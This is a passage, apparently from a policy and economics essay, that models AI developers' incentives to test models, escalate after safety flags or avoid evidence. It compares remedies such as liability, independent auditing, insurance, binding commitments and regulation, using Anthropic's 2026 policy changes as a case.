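In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. The company's reason would apply even to a developer that cared only about society. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, it could no longer do useful safety research and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

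In the running example, this argument adds a cost to C. With a rival in the market, escalation costs society $25 million and prevents $1 billion of harm. Suppose it also lets a less careful company take the lead, which raises the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. Escalation then costs another $150 million, so p* rises to 17.5%, and a 14% probability of danger after a flag no longer justifies escalation. If the chance of catastrophe rises by only one point, p* is 12.5% and the same flag does justify it. The argument can therefore be right, but that depends on the size of the increase in catastrophe risk, which nobody can measure and which the company has a financial interest in overestimating.

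Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective-action problem is real but raise several objections. A company that paused would show that it took the danger seriously, which might prompt governments to solve the problem for everyone. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release would not have the same effect. Other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. Williams and Freund still prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that they doubted the company would ever have kept.

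In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong enough. He also points out that the company's conditional commitments don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has weaker safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead.

Gan's model partly supports these critics. In the model, when one lab slows down, the industry gets some, but far from all, of the benefit of a common rule. But the labs are all equally careful, so the model can't be used to test the claim that a lab that pauses hands the lead to a less careful one.

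Anthropic has since delayed work without waiting for its rivals. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This suggests that a delay need not be commercially ruinous, but one morning's share price is weak evidence, especially because rumors of a major breakthrough at the company had spread over the weekend.

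In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) argues that good practices can also spread through competition. As Anthropic's chief executive, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the example, the developer would therefore lose less by escalating, because better staff and a better reputation would make up for some of the lost business.

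### When it costs money to know

Free information can't hurt someone who can ignore it, but a developer often can't ignore a test result, because courts, regulators, employees and journalists may learn of it too.

Suppose a court would make the developer bear 10% of the harm from a model it hadn't tested, but 30% if it released a model that it knew had failed a test. After a flag, releasing the model would now cost the developer $84 million on average, so it would escalate. That is what society wants. But the developer can foresee this before it buys the test:

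| | Average loss to the developer |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | $4 million |
| Test and escalate after a flag, not counting the price of the test | $6.5 million |

A legal penalty for ignoring warnings has given the developer a reason to avoid receiving them. The test is now worth minus $2.5 million to the developer, which would refuse to run it even for free.

People behave this way in experiments. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reviews studies in which participants divide money with someone else and can stay uncertain about how their choice affects that person. Many use that uncertainty as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair.

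Evidence from companies is less direct. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that after cyberattacks, companies bury investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and it expects the same to happen with AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible flaw may later implicate the company, so companies in dangerous industries have a reason to discourage such records unless the law requires them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) says that AI companies may avoid researching or publicizing anything that could hurt sales or bring stricter regulation.

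A company's own safety policy can also discourage it from acknowledging dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to make the declaration, and Anthropic cited the problem when it changed the policy.

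*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) disagrees that records are mainly a burden. It studies nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and concludes that transparency lowers responsible developers' legal exposure. It also acknowledges that companies strengthen negligence claims against themselves when they publicly recognize catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards. Both can be true, because whether records help or hurt a company depends on whether it acted on its warnings.

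### Reading the result through a different threshold

A developer can also bias a test without being dishonest, by setting the cut-off that minimizes its own losses. On the graded score introduced earlier, the best cut-off for society is 1.11. For a developer that bears 10% of the harm, the best cut-off is about 2.4, so it needs much stronger evidence before escalating.

| | Society's cut-off | The developer's cut-off |
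|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81% | 35% |
| False alarm rate | 13% | 0.8% |
| Value of the test to society | $25.2 million | $13.1 million |

Its staff could defend the higher cut-off in good faith, because it lowers the share of alarms that are false from about 89% to 54%. But the higher cut-off also loses almost half of the test's value to society. Evaluators who want a model to pass can have a similar effect by putting less effort into elicitation, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a high cut-off.

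### What each remedy changes

The main remedies change different parts of the calculation, so one can fail where another works. The developer bears 10% of the harm, except where the table lists a different share.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer's share of B | Raising the share to 25% lowers the developer's threshold to 10%, and it buys the test |
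| Mandatory testing | Whether the test takes place | The developer tests, then releases the model anyway |
| Public funding | The price of the test | No effect at a 10% share, but decisive if the share is between 18% and 24% |
| Independent auditors | The cut-off and the quality of the test | Value to society rises from $13.1 million to $25.2 million if the developer must act on flags |
| Shared results | How many people can act on a flag | Depends on what customers, rivals and regulators do |
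| Binding commitment | The response to a flag | Society gains the full $26.3 million before the cost of the test |
| One rule for all developers | The harm and business that shift to rivals | The threshold falls from 75% to 25% |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies will spend more on checking their AI systems when unverified risk costs them more, whether through lawsuits, insurance requirements or damage to their reputation. Insurance also helps when a developer would go bankrupt before it could pay for all the harm it caused. If the law required $2.5 billion of cover, the developer and its insurer would together bear 25% of the harm from a $10 billion catastrophe, and the developer would have a financial reason to test its systems if its premium depended on testing.

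Courts can remove the penalty for knowing about a danger by holding a developer equally responsible for dangers it should have tested for. If the developer bore 30% of the harm whether or not it had tested, it would value the test at $3.9 million and buy it.

Another possibility is a safe harbor, a legal protection for those who look for dangers and report them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought this could reveal risks earlier. But a safe harbor can also reward bad tests. Suppose a developer bears only 10% of the harm, instead of 30%, when its model has passed a test. The original test is then worth $5.5 million to the developer, but a sham test that passes every model is worth $8 million. The law would have to protect honest testing and reporting without treating every pass as proof of care.

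Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors examine whole companies using confidential information, then publish their conclusions. They define four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all leading developers, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

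An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may come to share the developer's cut-off. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, as the United States has for financial auditing. Anthropic's proposal for legislation, as The Decoder describes it, would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies.

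Auditing safety measures still leaves developers free to race. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on speed. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The probability would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%.

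Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a bigger lead before rivals notice. Sharing evaluation results quickly would help rivals notice sooner. But publishing everything could help attackers, so the workshop participants suggested sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that competing labs also work together on safety research, which would make safeguards cheaper for all of them.

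A developer that bears 10% of the harm would not voluntarily commit to escalating after every flag. A binding commitment would cost it $2.5 million on average, plus $2 million for the test, so a reward worth $5 million, such as a government contract or a lower insurance premium, would be enough to make it worthwhile. That is well below the $24.3 million that society as a whole would gain. The developer would have to commit before seeing the test result, because escalating after a flag would cost it about $22 million more on average than releasing the model, far more than the reward.

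A committed developer loses money on every flag, so someone else should run the test. The most effective combination in the example is a binding response and an independent evaluator. Liability is still useful for dangers that nobody thought to test for. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and would not let companies escape lawsuits just by complying with the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and adds that liability isn't enough on its own.

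### Regulators have biases too

A regulator can make the opposite mistake and be too cautious. People would blame it if a model it approved helped to cause an epidemic, but if it held back a harmless model, patients would never know that they might have had a new treatment sooner. Critics have long made the same complaint about drug regulation.

If a regulator counts all of the harm but only 10% of the cost of escalating, or $5 million, its action threshold is 0.25%. Even a model that passes the test has a 0.45% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator would escalate whatever the result, and the test would again be worth nothing.

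| Who decides | Society's average loss if B is $2 billion | If B is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A developer who always releases | $40 million | $200 million |
| Someone who tests and follows the result | $15.7 million | $47.7 million |
| A regulator who always escalates | $50 million | $50 million |

In the running example, the overcautious regulator does more damage than the careless developer. But with $10 billion at stake, the regulator does almost as well as someone who uses the test. Giving regulators the final decision is therefore much easier to justify for the worst catastrophes than for moderate harms.

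Regulators also know less about the models than developers do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this gap as the central difficulty of regulating AI. A regulator that sees only what a developer chooses to show it may have to rely on a weaker test. Giving evaluators employee-like access, as Amodei recommends, would narrow the gap.

A regulator's power can also serve other ends. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Mowshowitz, who wants firmer rules than Anthropic's, worries that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for unrelated demands.

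Governments are not always too cautious, either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's September 2026 message to the companies as telling them to press ahead and police themselves. A government that wants its own companies to win a race has a high threshold for acting on a warning, for the same reason the companies do.

A regulator is easier to hold to account if it must publish its estimates of B, C and the probability of danger each time it blocks or permits a release. It should also have to review the models it blocked. If most of them turned out to be harmless, that alone would not show it was wrong to block them, because most alarms from a useful test can be false. But a regulator that blocks models that pass the test as often as models that are flagged isn't using the test.
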